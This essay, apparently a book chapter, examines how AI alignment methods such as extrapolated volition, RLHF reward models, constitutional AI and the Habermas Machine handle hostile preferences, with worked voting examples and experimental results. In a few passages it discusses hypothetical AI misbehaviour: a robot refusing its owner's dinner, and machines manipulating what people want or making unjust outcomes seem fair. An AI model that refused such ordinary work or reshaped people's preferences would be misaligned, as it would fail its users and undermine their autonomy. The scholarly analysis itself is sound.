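Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a powerful machine should correct humanity's preferences before acting on them. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed. He called these shared wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

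Extrapolation goes further than Harsanyi's informed preferences because it also considers what people wish they were like. A homeowner who is ashamed of his dislike of another religion would lose that dislike under extrapolation, even if learning more facts would not change it. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to prevent the machine from acting than to make it act. A determined minority could then block a persecution, but it might also block a rescue, in which case the machine would do nothing while the neighbours expelled the family themselves.

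The obvious objection is that people's extrapolated preferences might still be cruel. Gibbard's Caligula already knows the facts and reasons well, and a man who is proud of his hatred may wish he hated more. Growing up further together would help if people's descendants became more tolerant, but they could also become less tolerant. The deliberative polls don't show which is more likely, because a weekend's discussion is far less than Yudkowsky had in mind.

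He took the objection seriously and considered, as one safeguard, a "Last Judge", a person who could review the result and veto it but not change it. The judge would need to recognise a cruel outcome, so the protection would come from the judge's own moral views, not from the extrapolation.

Yudkowsky's main reason for not writing a ban on cruelty into the machine was that other people might write in something else. He asked what he would want Al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building it. He would not want them to install their own morality, and he thought everyone should show the same restraint. His argument is strong against installing a long list of one group's values, but weaker against a rule that gives no weight to anyone's wish to see others suffer, because most groups of programmers could accept that rule and their victims would benefit from it.

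### How chatbots learn from comparisons

Nobody knows how to compute an extrapolated volition. Companies that build chatbots use a cruder, three-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) examines this method as a system of voting.

1. People, known as annotators, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
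2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The usual formula for the second step makes the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z equal to

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

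where r is an answer's score. If 60 out of 100 people prefer a demeaning joke to a harmless one, the demeaning joke's score has to be higher by the logarithm of 60/40, which is about 0.41. Halpern and colleagues point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable. It assumes that there is one correct score for everybody, and that people who disagree are making random errors about it.

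The score also leaves out how much people care. Suppose each of the 60 gains 1 unit of utility from the demeaning joke, while each of the other 40, who belong to the group it ridicules, loses 10. The joke changes total utility by 60 − 400 = −340. It still wins the comparisons by 60 to 40, and would do so even if each of the 40 lost 1,000 units.

Inconsistent answers can bring back some of the missing information, because people sometimes pick the answer they like less when their preference is weak, but hardly ever when it is strong. If each person's choices followed the formula above, with r as that person's own utility, someone who gains 1 unit from the demeaning joke would pick it only 73% of the time. The joke would then get about 44 votes out of 100 and lose. But if each of the 60 gained 3 units, they would pick it 95% of the time and it would win with 57 votes, although total utility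 would still fall by 220. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that two populations can produce identical comparisons and still differ in which answer has the higher total utility, because the curve in the formula flattens out.

The third step can enlarge a small majority. The 60% of people who preferred the demeaning joke amount to odds of 1.5 to 1 in its favour. If the chatbot was equally likely to tell either joke before training, and developers multiply the scores by 10, the odds that it tells the demeaning one become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot then tells that joke 98% of the time.

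### The voting rule inside the score

Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, fitting scores to more than two answers ranks them exactly as Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule does. Borda's rule ranks answers by the average share of people who prefer each one to another answer drawn at random. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) note that fitting scores amounts to using this rule even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

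Borda's rule favours compromises, which can protect a minority. Suppose the chatbot can also refuse to tell a joke. The 60 people rank the demeaning joke first, the harmless joke second and the refusal last. The other 40 rank the harmless joke first, the refusal second and the demeaning joke last.

| Share of people who prefer | To the demeaning joke | To the harmless joke | To the refusal | Average |
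|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demeaning joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The harmless joke | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| The refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the demeaning joke to the harmless one, but the harmless one wins because everybody prefers it to a refusal. If nobody had thought to include a refusal, the demeaning joke would have won.

Two technical decisions can reverse the result. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores, because they consider the minority's votes noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns Borda's rule into one that ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The demeaning joke wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

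The other decision is which answers to compare. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Borda's rule is sensitive to them. If the comparison includes four versions of the demeaning joke instead of one, and people split evenly between any two of them, each version averages 54%. The harmless joke falls to 52%, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because most of its contests are now against versions of the joke that beats it. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, correct for this by giving less weight to answers with many near-copies, but a designer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

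A real reward model can also fail a much weaker test, which is to score one answer above another when every annotator prefers it. The model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so all its scores depend on the same set of adjustable numbers, and changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind may fail the test because it fits the more numerous or more influential comparisons first. Kaplow and Shavell objected to theories of fairness because such theories sometimes override a unanimous preference. Training a reward model can do the same by accident, without making the result fairer to anyone.

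Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that chooses among answers at random instead of compressing the votes into scores. It sets the probabilities so that no rival mixture would beat it on average. Among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee against losing total utility. But when one answer beats every other by a majority, the method always picks that answer, so it would choose the demeaning joke every time.

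Developers could instead collect more information from each person. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of preference exist and how common each is. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. With this information, a developer could see that the joke hurts the 40 people far more than it pleases the 60. But even with better measures of intensity, the developer would be back to Harsanyi's sum, where enough mildly hostile people can still outweigh their victims.

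A cap on harm would be more direct. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to train a system to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. This is an output filter in Goodin's sense, and it needs no information about motives. How much the cap protects people depends on the baseline for measuring harm, which they set at a coin toss between the two options in each decision. If a machine's only decision is whether to expel one person, who would lose 100 units of welfare, then expelling her with a probability of one half counts as no harm. To rule out expulsion, the designer would have to guarantee her 50 units more than she would get on average from the coin toss.

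### How developers filter harmful wants

Developers filter preferences at several points, so chatbots don't usually repeat whatever their annotators enjoy. OpenAI described an early version of this filtering in a 2022 paper on a system called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, choosing them partly for their skill at spotting harmful content. Its written instructions said that a harmless answer does not denigrate members of particular groups, so contractors were supposed to mark down demeaning jokes even if they enjoyed them.

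Such annotators are applying a standard that somebody else wrote, much as jurors do, rather than voting for what they want. Averaging their answers makes more sense in that case because they are all judging the same question, but it also makes their scores poor evidence of what the public prefers.

In the same year, the AI company Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model, rather than human annotators, judges the harmfulness of answers using a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody must still choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, contains rules that users cannot switch off. One prohibits hateful content aimed at protected groups, no matter how many users might want it.

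Companies have also asked the public to help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through the online platform Polis. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Before using the results, the organisers removed hateful statements, duplicates, nonsense, and proposals that were irrelevant or technically impossible.

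They then favoured statements that were popular in each of the two opinion groups Polis had identified. Polis's measure multiplies the groups' levels of support, so a rule accepted by 90% of each group scores 0.81, while a rule accepted by everybody in the first group and 30% of the second scores 0.30. Proposals that one side wants to impose on the other therefore score low. Rules that put the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, failed for lack of agreement. The measure does not similarly protect a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group. If 90% of each group had wanted a chatbot to insult the Roma, that proposal would also have scored 0.81, and only the moderators' decision to remove hateful statements would have stopped it.

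OpenAI published a similar exercise, called collective alignment, in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some parts where they didn't. Participants also favored allowing political content tailored to individuals, but the company declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It postponed a change on erotica for consenting adults, which it said fitted its own intentions but needed more research.

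Neither of those preferences is malicious, and OpenAI had reasons for its caution. But the company decided which public preferences to act on, just as Anthropic and its partner had decided which statements were hateful. The developers had the final say in both exercises, with the public as advisers. The planner who might have ignored gay men's preferences in the 1950s had the same kind of power. The protection against its misuse is that companies publish what they removed or declined to act on, so that others can object.

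### Reading people's motives

The strongest argument for a machine is that, if it could identify people's motives, it could exclude only the votes that came from hostility. Dworkin relied on rights because a vote doesn't show whether someone cast it for personal or external reasons. But a right forbids a decision even when people have good reasons for it.

A homeowner might tell his council that he opposes a family's planning application because of parking. A machine with access to his past behaviour might find that he also opposed an application from a family of the same religion who had no car. If he cared only about parking, there might be a 5% chance of his doing that, compared with 80% if he were hostile to the religion. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of hostility would now be 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%. The machine could disregard his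 objection and still count those of neighbours who really can't park.

However, the calculation works only because it includes assumptions about how each kind of man would behave. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined such assumptions in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person's behaviour as the product of what he wants and how he turns his wants into actions. Many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. For example, a man who pursues his aims perfectly behaves just like a man who has the opposite aims and always does the worst thing for them. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any. An observer therefore has to add assumptions that he can't learn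 from behaviour, however much of it he sees.

In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that a machine can learn people's preferences from their choices if it assumes a minimum of rationality, which is that people generally make the right choice when it is obvious. It is logically possible, he said, that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so bad at losing that he kept playing the best move. But if someone always resigned when he could deliver an obvious checkmate, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Russell says people learn each other's preferences this way all the time, and a machine can start from easy choices and work towards harder ones.

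This is a good reply about what people want, and Russell thought that he and Armstrong differed mainly in emphasis. It does less to show why people want things. The homeowner's vote is an easy choice, so if we assume he is minimally rational, we can infer that he wants the family to stay away. But a perfectly rational man could vote that way out of hostility or because of parking. Alice's envy and mild sadism also lead to the same choices, even if she never makes a mistake. Joar Skalse and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2023, when they worked out how much can be learned about a person's aims from each kind of data. Several kinds, including choices and comparisons, cannot fully distinguish between possible aims.

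Irrationality makes the problem worse. The Future of Life Institute interview also covers people who lose their temper and later regret what they did. If the homeowner shouts at the family, the machine could treat this as evidence of a hostile preference that it should filter out, or as a lapse that doesn't reflect what he wants. The choice affects how the machine treats everything else he says about the family, and it requires a judgment about which of his moods reflects what he really wants.

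A machine can narrow the possibilities by watching people in more varied situations, as the carless family shows. Such a clear test would rarely arise by chance, and most of the useful evidence is in private conversations, messages and friendships. To learn the motives behind every vote, a council would need to watch its citizens' private lives closely. Officials could abuse this knowledge more easily than they could abuse a right against expulsion, which requires no information about anyone. People would also take more care to hide their motives once they knew that these mattered, just as the woman with the staples took care to reveal hers.

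### Who counts, and who sets the rule

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2020 that a machine cannot simply follow "society's" ethical views, because society has no single view until somebody decides how to construct one. Before the machine starts, its designers must choose whose views to include, how to identify those views, and how to combine them, so they can't leave these choices to the machine.

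The proposals differ in whom they include. InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, and Collective Constitutional AI drew on American adults. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive. Animals would then matter only as far as people's extrapolated wishes protected them. Dworkin's rule had the same problem with hens. Adrià Moret argued in 2023 that extrapolation should include other sentient creatures directly.

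Russell's machine would consider every person it affects, which creates what he calls the "Somalia problem". He imagines a household robot that refuses to cook its owner's dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. Few people would buy such a robot. But a robot that served only its owner would also carry out his malicious wishes, and Russell concludes that such machines are unacceptable. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. A defender of loyal machines could point out that lawyers and employees also work for particular people, and that the law restrains them without requiring them to serve everybody equally. A loyal machine would then need legal limits on what it may do for its owner, including limits that protect his neighbours.

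Including everybody's preferences doesn't give a minority much influence if the machine averages them. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used answers to an online survey about self-driving cars to estimate how much weight each person gave to factors such as the number and age of the people a crash would kill. They proposed averaging these weights to produce a single set for the car to follow. Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton tested this idea in 2023 on a population with two groups. Even when everybody reported their preferences honestly, the minority got its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap grew as the groups disagreed more.

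A version with only two considerations shows why. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with both arrows the same length. If the arrows are at right angles and the minority is 30% of the population, the average arrow matches the minority's view in about 26% of disputed cases. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups disagree about nearly everything, this falls to about 13%. The minority therefore has less influence over disputed cases the more the majority disagrees with it.

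### Misreporting and manipulation

People can also lie to the machine. If it averages the weights people report, anyone who expects to lose can gain by exaggerating, which gives others a reason to exaggerate too. Feffer and his co-authors found that this contest sometimes has no stable outcome. When there is one, the majority wins every dispute. Baum also saw manipulation as a danger for machines that follow society's aggregate views.

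Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One rule has people vote on each decision separately and ignores how strongly they say they feel, so exaggeration is useless. But the strength of people's feelings showed that the demeaning joke did more harm than good. Under this rule, with a simple majority, the joke wins again by 60 to 40.

Another rule gives everyone an equal chance of being picked at random and follows the chosen person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Under this rule, the chatbot would tell the demeaning joke 60% of the time, and a victim with 150 hostile neighbours would have a 1 in 151 chance of deciding whether she stays. A society that wants the machine to respond to strong feelings therefore has to accept some risk of exaggeration or check people's reports against evidence that is hard to fake.

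Russell worries that a machine built to satisfy preferences could gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy, as governments have often done with propaganda. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that social media may already do something similar, because programs that maximise clicks can push people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. In his essay he also asks whether a machine should serve a person's present self, a future self or some average over time.

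A machine that could change people's preferences might be able to end the neighbours' hostility, as a good discussion sometimes does. But it could remove the conflict just as completely by persuading the victim that she would rather live elsewhere, which would mean changing one person's mind instead of 150.

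## What experiments show about machines in group decisions

Researchers have begun to test machines in group decisions, though these machines have much less power than one that could change what its users want. A machine can help people deliberate, represent people who are absent, or make the decision itself. Most of the experiments concern the first role. The best known tested the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a divided group can endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas.

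### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), participants work in groups of about five but never speak to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of between 10 and 200 words, usually with reasons.
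2. A language model, which is a program that generates text, drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member of the group would rank the 16 drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process from step 2 to produce several winning statements.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
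6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The participants rank these too, and finally choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The second model learned to predict rankings from those of earlier participants. Unlike the reward models developers use to train chatbots, it lets the correct score vary from person to person.

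Unlike Borda's rule, the voting rule here, the Schulze method, gives the same result however many near-copies of a statement there are. But if one statement would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the method always picks it. Suppose three people in a group of five want to keep a religious minority off their street, and all three rank a statement saying so first. That statement wins, however strongly the other two object. The rule can only choose among the statements it is given, so any protection for the other two has to come from the model that drafts the statements.

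### Agreement and minority opinions

The experiments involved 5,734 adults living in the UK. In one of them, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, gave that person some training, and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

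This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critiques. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no clear difference between the machine's and the people's statements in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's main advantage is probably speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

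Using the machine also brought people's opinions closer together. Across the three main samples, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In groups of five split three to two, that is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group, since each such change raises the lead from 20 points to 60. In the first of those samples, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

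In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediator, and agreement did not change. The paper's summary describes this as a direct exchange of views, but nobody could reply to anyone else, so the result doesn't show how the machine compares with a conversation. Mediation may also matter more than whether a machine does it, since opinions converged in a similar way in groups where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

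Tessler and colleagues measured how the statements treated minority opinions, using software that places a text on a line between the two sides of an issue. If the minority's opinion is at 0 and the majority's at 100, a statement that gives every person equal weight should fall at 71, because the minority made up 29% of the average divided group. The first statements fell there. The statements revised after the critiques fell at 64, so they gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. People's own opinions moved more often towards the majority. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in about 30% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%.

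"Minority" here means whoever holds the less popular opinion. The extra weight would help a Roma participant among four prejudiced neighbours, and equally a prejudiced participant among four tolerant ones. It does nothing for people who aren't in the group. If groups of five were drawn at random, 77% of them would have nobody from an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of the population, and so nobody from that minority to write a critique.

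Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, members discussed nine questions, including Brexit, prisons and asylum. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no experts or evidence sessions, so the changes can't have come from the kind of testimony that deliberative polls provide. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it compares the same people's answers before and after, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with human mediators.

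### What happens to hostile opinions

We can learn little about hostile opinions from the experiments, because the researchers tried to avoid them. A language model generated 10,000 questions, which the team reviewed for safety, ethics and clarity, among other things, partly to reduce the risk of offensive comments. About 5,500 remained. Goodin's input filter removes hostile preferences themselves, whereas this review removed questions that might have prompted people to express them. A council can't avoid hostile opinions this way, because it has to decide on a planning application even when it comes from an unpopular family.

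Some participants may still have written hostile things about asylum seekers or prisoners. The machine cannot check facts or moderate what people write, and Tessler and colleagues warn that it "may generate an ill-informed or harmful output" if people's opinions are harmful. They add that other democratic procedures have the same weakness.

A less obvious danger is that the design could hide hostility behind polite wording. The drafting model learned from statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and most people rate a polite statement above a crude one. If three neighbours write that they can't stand a certain religion and two write about parking, the machine might produce a paragraph about preserving the character of the street. All five could endorse it, including the two who bear the family no ill will and might have objected to the cruder version. The council would then see the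 hostility as a shared concern about the street. I know of no evidence that the machine has done this, but searching for wording everyone can accept would not in itself prevent it.

### The designers' assessment in 2026

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider what would have to change before anyone used such a machine in politics. Much the same team wrote this paper, so their doubts about the machine deserve more attention than their hopes for it.

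The researchers note that the machine relies on people sincerely writing what they think. Someone who used it repeatedly might learn to manipulate the result, for example by overstating an opinion to pull the group's statement towards it. The researchers don't know how often people would do this, or whether people would deliberate in good faith at all if something real were at stake. Participants in these experiments had almost nothing at stake, unlike the neighbours of an unpopular family, who have a lot.

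The experiments used groups of up to five. A machine that had to please 1,000 people might produce a short, bland statement, and it would be hard to check whether that statement reflected what those people wrote. The 2026 paper proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a common statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

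This makes the process easier to check, but each stage can lose some residents' views. If every stage adopted the majority's view, 216 residents could decide for all 1,000 if they held six of the ten seats at six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes that very unlikely, but one family's objection might appear in its own table's statement and be missing two stages later.

The designers suggest organisers could choose a voting rule that gives minorities more influence. They also say the machine should produce proposals for people to accept or reject, not binding policy. Protecting a victim would then be up to whoever votes on the proposal.

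### Objections to a private mediator

Joshua Cohen, a theorist of deliberative democracy, and Kugelberg suggest in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025) that participants may have liked the machine's statements because they trusted it as objective, and that this trust may depend on a misunderstanding of how it works. Its designers had to choose, for instance, how to combine rankings and how to tune its models. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but if they took the result for a neutral summary, they may have overlooked that the rule for combining rankings lets three people outvote two.

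In a later paper, the designers suggest showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, which would be a partial remedy. They also note that people often distrust algorithms, even ones that do better than humans, and this would have counted against the machine. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by showing the same statement to two sets of people and telling only one set that a machine wrote it.

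Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine's designers treat agreement as the purpose of deliberation and misread Habermas, who thought people should be open to agreement but didn't expect them always to reach it. The machine always returns a winning statement, so it can't report that a family and its neighbours have irreconcilable aims. Palomo Hernández also objects that the designers alone decided which questions were too extreme or offensive to discuss, since in a democracy people should be able to challenge the agenda.

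Some of Palomo Hernández's objections apply more to the experiments than to the machine, and he concedes that a group could choose its own questions. On the objection about agreement, the designers reply that a statement may record a disagreement, for example that the group agrees on one matter but not on another. Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted approval. That is true of the 2022 version, but the later one combines rankings and so ignores how strongly people feel.

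His most important objection is that endorsing a text isn't the same as reasoning with other people. Participants write in private, and nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Writing in private also means that nobody asks participants to justify a malicious preference, and being asked might weaken it. The office worker can tell the machine that he hopes his colleague will miss her promotion without having to face her.

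But Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that people who write privately are under less pressure to say what others want to hear. If the Roma participants in the Bulgarian poll were giving in to the majority, writing privately to a mediator might have spared them some of that pressure, although they would still have read statements that leaned towards the majority's opinion.

Another objection is that some people have more to lose than others. Spang and Coeckelbergh raise it in a response to the original study, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. The machine gives each person's ranking the same weight, so a family that could lose its home counts no more than a neighbour who would like a quieter street. The designers chose rankings partly because people can exaggerate how strongly they feel. But a person's stake also depends on facts that a council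 can check, such as who lives in the house.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that accounts of AI-assisted deliberation tend to ignore the organised factions that compete for political power. A residents' association could tell its members what to write, and the machine would count their identical complaints as separate opinions.

### Machines that help people talk to one another

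A machine can also assist a conversation rather than replace it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested a chat assistant for divisive political conversations online. It suggested wording for messages, which its user could accept, change or ignore. When one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. Neither changed position on the policy they were discussing.

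This is a different kind of success from the Habermas Machine's, because people may become more tolerant of each other even if they still disagree. A minority needs that tolerance from neighbours who will never like its members. However, the experiment measured willingness to let opponents speak, which is quite different from willingness to have them as neighbours.

Software may also help with unequal participation. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* is about agents that join online discussions in Afghanistan and can manage time and encourage people to take part. According to a 2026 paper by the designers of an automatically moderated platform, participants in online deliberative polls rated discussions on the platform about as highly as discussions with human moderators. The ratings covered such things as whether the group had considered opposing arguments,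 but they don't show whether the groups made equally good decisions.

### Getting the losers to accept a decision

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side of a group decision to accept the result as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether a machine could increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online research platform and asked them to vote on three proposals: to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and to make companies strongly prioritise domestic applicants over foreign ones.

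The experiment used a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about the participant's life and opinions, and an interactive chart of earlier interviewees. The chart arranged these people by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants had to look at three people with different predicted views, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences.

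| | Saw the chart | Did not see the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Had no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

The researchers then announced the opposite of whatever decision each participant wanted, and they selected the people on the chart so that the average predicted support matched the announcement.

Among people who hadn't been interviewed, the chart raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, the average person who saw the chart trusted the process more than about three-quarters of those who didn't. The chart had a similar effect on people's understanding of how the group had reached its decision, and a smaller, less certain effect on their willingness to comply. It made no meaningful difference to their support for the policies, and it didn't clearly make them more curious about the other participants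 or more willing to engage with them.

The interview made people feel more heard but seemed to weaken the benefits of the chart. Among those interviewed, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and so were more resentful when they lost.

The comparison groups saw nothing about the other voters, so the experiment doesn't show that AI was necessary. A booklet of real people's stories might have worked as well. The interviewer and the predictions made the stories easy to collect and arrange, and the team ran more than 90 interviews in two days.

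The result is encouraging when hostile neighbours lose, because they may accept a decision to let a family stay even if they still dislike the family, and that would make the decision easier to enforce. It is more troubling when the family loses. The chart made people trust a decision that the researchers had invented, using a deliberately unrepresentative selection of views. A council could use the same technique to make an unjust expulsion feel fair, even to its victims. More consent from the losers is therefore good only when there are other reasons to think the decision acceptable.

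### Machines that speak for absent people

The predictions on Fulay and colleagues' chart also test, on a small scale, whether a language model can stand in for a citizen. The model used each person's interview to estimate how strongly they would support each proposal. Its predictions matched people's earlier answers 82% of the time on average.

That is a high figure for guessing what someone thinks, but the model had unusually good material from 45-minute interviews that included questions on the same three policy topics. An absent citizen who has never given an interview would be harder to represent. Participants also had to agree to share their recordings with other participants, so they had a reason to hide any ugly motives. A stand-in's votes can't reflect prejudices that people hid, which might be an advantage, or fears they were too embarrassed to mention.

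A model's average accuracy can hide how often it misrepresents one group. Suppose 80% of a town opposes building a hostel and 20% supports it. A model could be right about 90% of the opponents and only half of the supporters, and still be 82% accurate overall. It would also put support for the hostel at 18%, which is close to the truth.

Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that language models may be less accurate about people who naturally write in non-standard English or another language, people who struggle to put their views into words, and anyone unlike the people in the training data. Members of a disliked minority may well fall into all of these groups. People over 65 were underrepresented among those who trained the Habermas Machine. It worked equally well overall with a representative sample, but its designers say its accuracy for particular groups still needs to be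 tested.

The Habermas Machine itself relies on stand-ins, because it predicts each person's vote before it shows anyone a statement. Its small prediction model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, because it had learned from people's actual rankings, which suggests that training for the task matters more than size. Wrong predictions do limited damage because participants then rank the surviving statements and criticise the winner, but an absent person can't correct the machine this way.

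Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, survey other work on machines in group decisions, including systems that help people delegate their votes to others who think like them. They also cover research on whether language models can weigh arguments the way people do when they deliberate, which is a different test from predicting votes. A model could predict a prejudiced neighbour's vote perfectly without accounting for whether a good discussion would have changed his mind. A model that tried to reason on his behalf would be closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences, but it would share their problem, which is that nobody can check the answer against anything he has actually said.

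### Machines that change what people want

A mediator is supposed to find out what a group wants, but it may also change what the group wants. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds with the Habermas Machine, and that it hadn't changed in 60%. The designers found no clear evidence that statements leaning towards one side had pulled people that way, though the estimate from the citizens' assembly pointed slightly in that direction and the number of groups was small.

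Other systems have a stronger influence. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. AI may also influence people without arguing with them. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, some of whom wrote about social issues with an assistant that offered biased suggestions for completing their text. The suggestions shifted the writers' own attitudes.

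This complicates a suggestion by the Habermas Machine's designers that AI could coach participants to express their opinions before a deliberation. A coach that changed what people thought would alter the preferences that the machine was about to combine. The machine itself may also change what people think, without anyone intending it. Its developers trained it to write statements that people endorse, and this training rewards statements that persuade people as well as those that match what they already think.

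Persuasion can also reduce a harmful preference. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, the psychologist David Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Researchers randomly assigned them to a conversation with a language model that tried to debunk the theory or to one of two comparison conditions. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief in such theories, and participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

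Of these experiments, this one comes closest to having a machine deal with a harmful preference. It suggests that factual correction can reduce some hostility as well as mistaken belief, which is more than the Bulgarian poll clearly achieved. But each participant talked to the machine alone, and there was no group or decision. The researchers had also decided beforehand which belief was wrong and told the model to argue against it. The same method could presumably make people more hostile if its operator wanted that.

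When decisions are based on preferences, a successful persuader can make almost any decision look justified. If a machine first persuades 60% of a town to want a hostel closed and then reports that 60% want it closed, the report is accurate but gives no independent support for closing it. The most eloquent members of a deliberating group pose a similar problem, but they can answer each other, and none of them talks to everyone in private.

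### A machine that makes the decision

None of these experiments let a machine make a binding decision about people. The Habermas Machine chose which draft statements to show, and Fulay and colleagues' participants learned of a simulated result. The designers' 2026 paper discusses a real case, the American system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether that was fair to old people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm that weighs ten factors replaced it.

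Here people deliberated about the rule and the machine applied it. The machine doesn't have to learn what anyone wants, so a citizen who would prefer a kidney to go to someone of his own religion can't influence an individual case. He could have raised his preference only in the consultation, where he would have had to defend it. But the process took 20 years. It also worked for a decision that hospitals make repeatedly, whereas a town may decide only once whether to close its hostel.

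### The comparison that is missing

None of the experiments described here tests whether a machine handles harmful preferences better than deliberation does. That would require giving both the same decision, with harmful preferences present. Researchers compared the Habermas Machine with amateur mediators and with people reading one another's opinions, but on questions chosen to avoid offence. The Bulgarian poll involved real prejudice and real discussion but did not include a machine.

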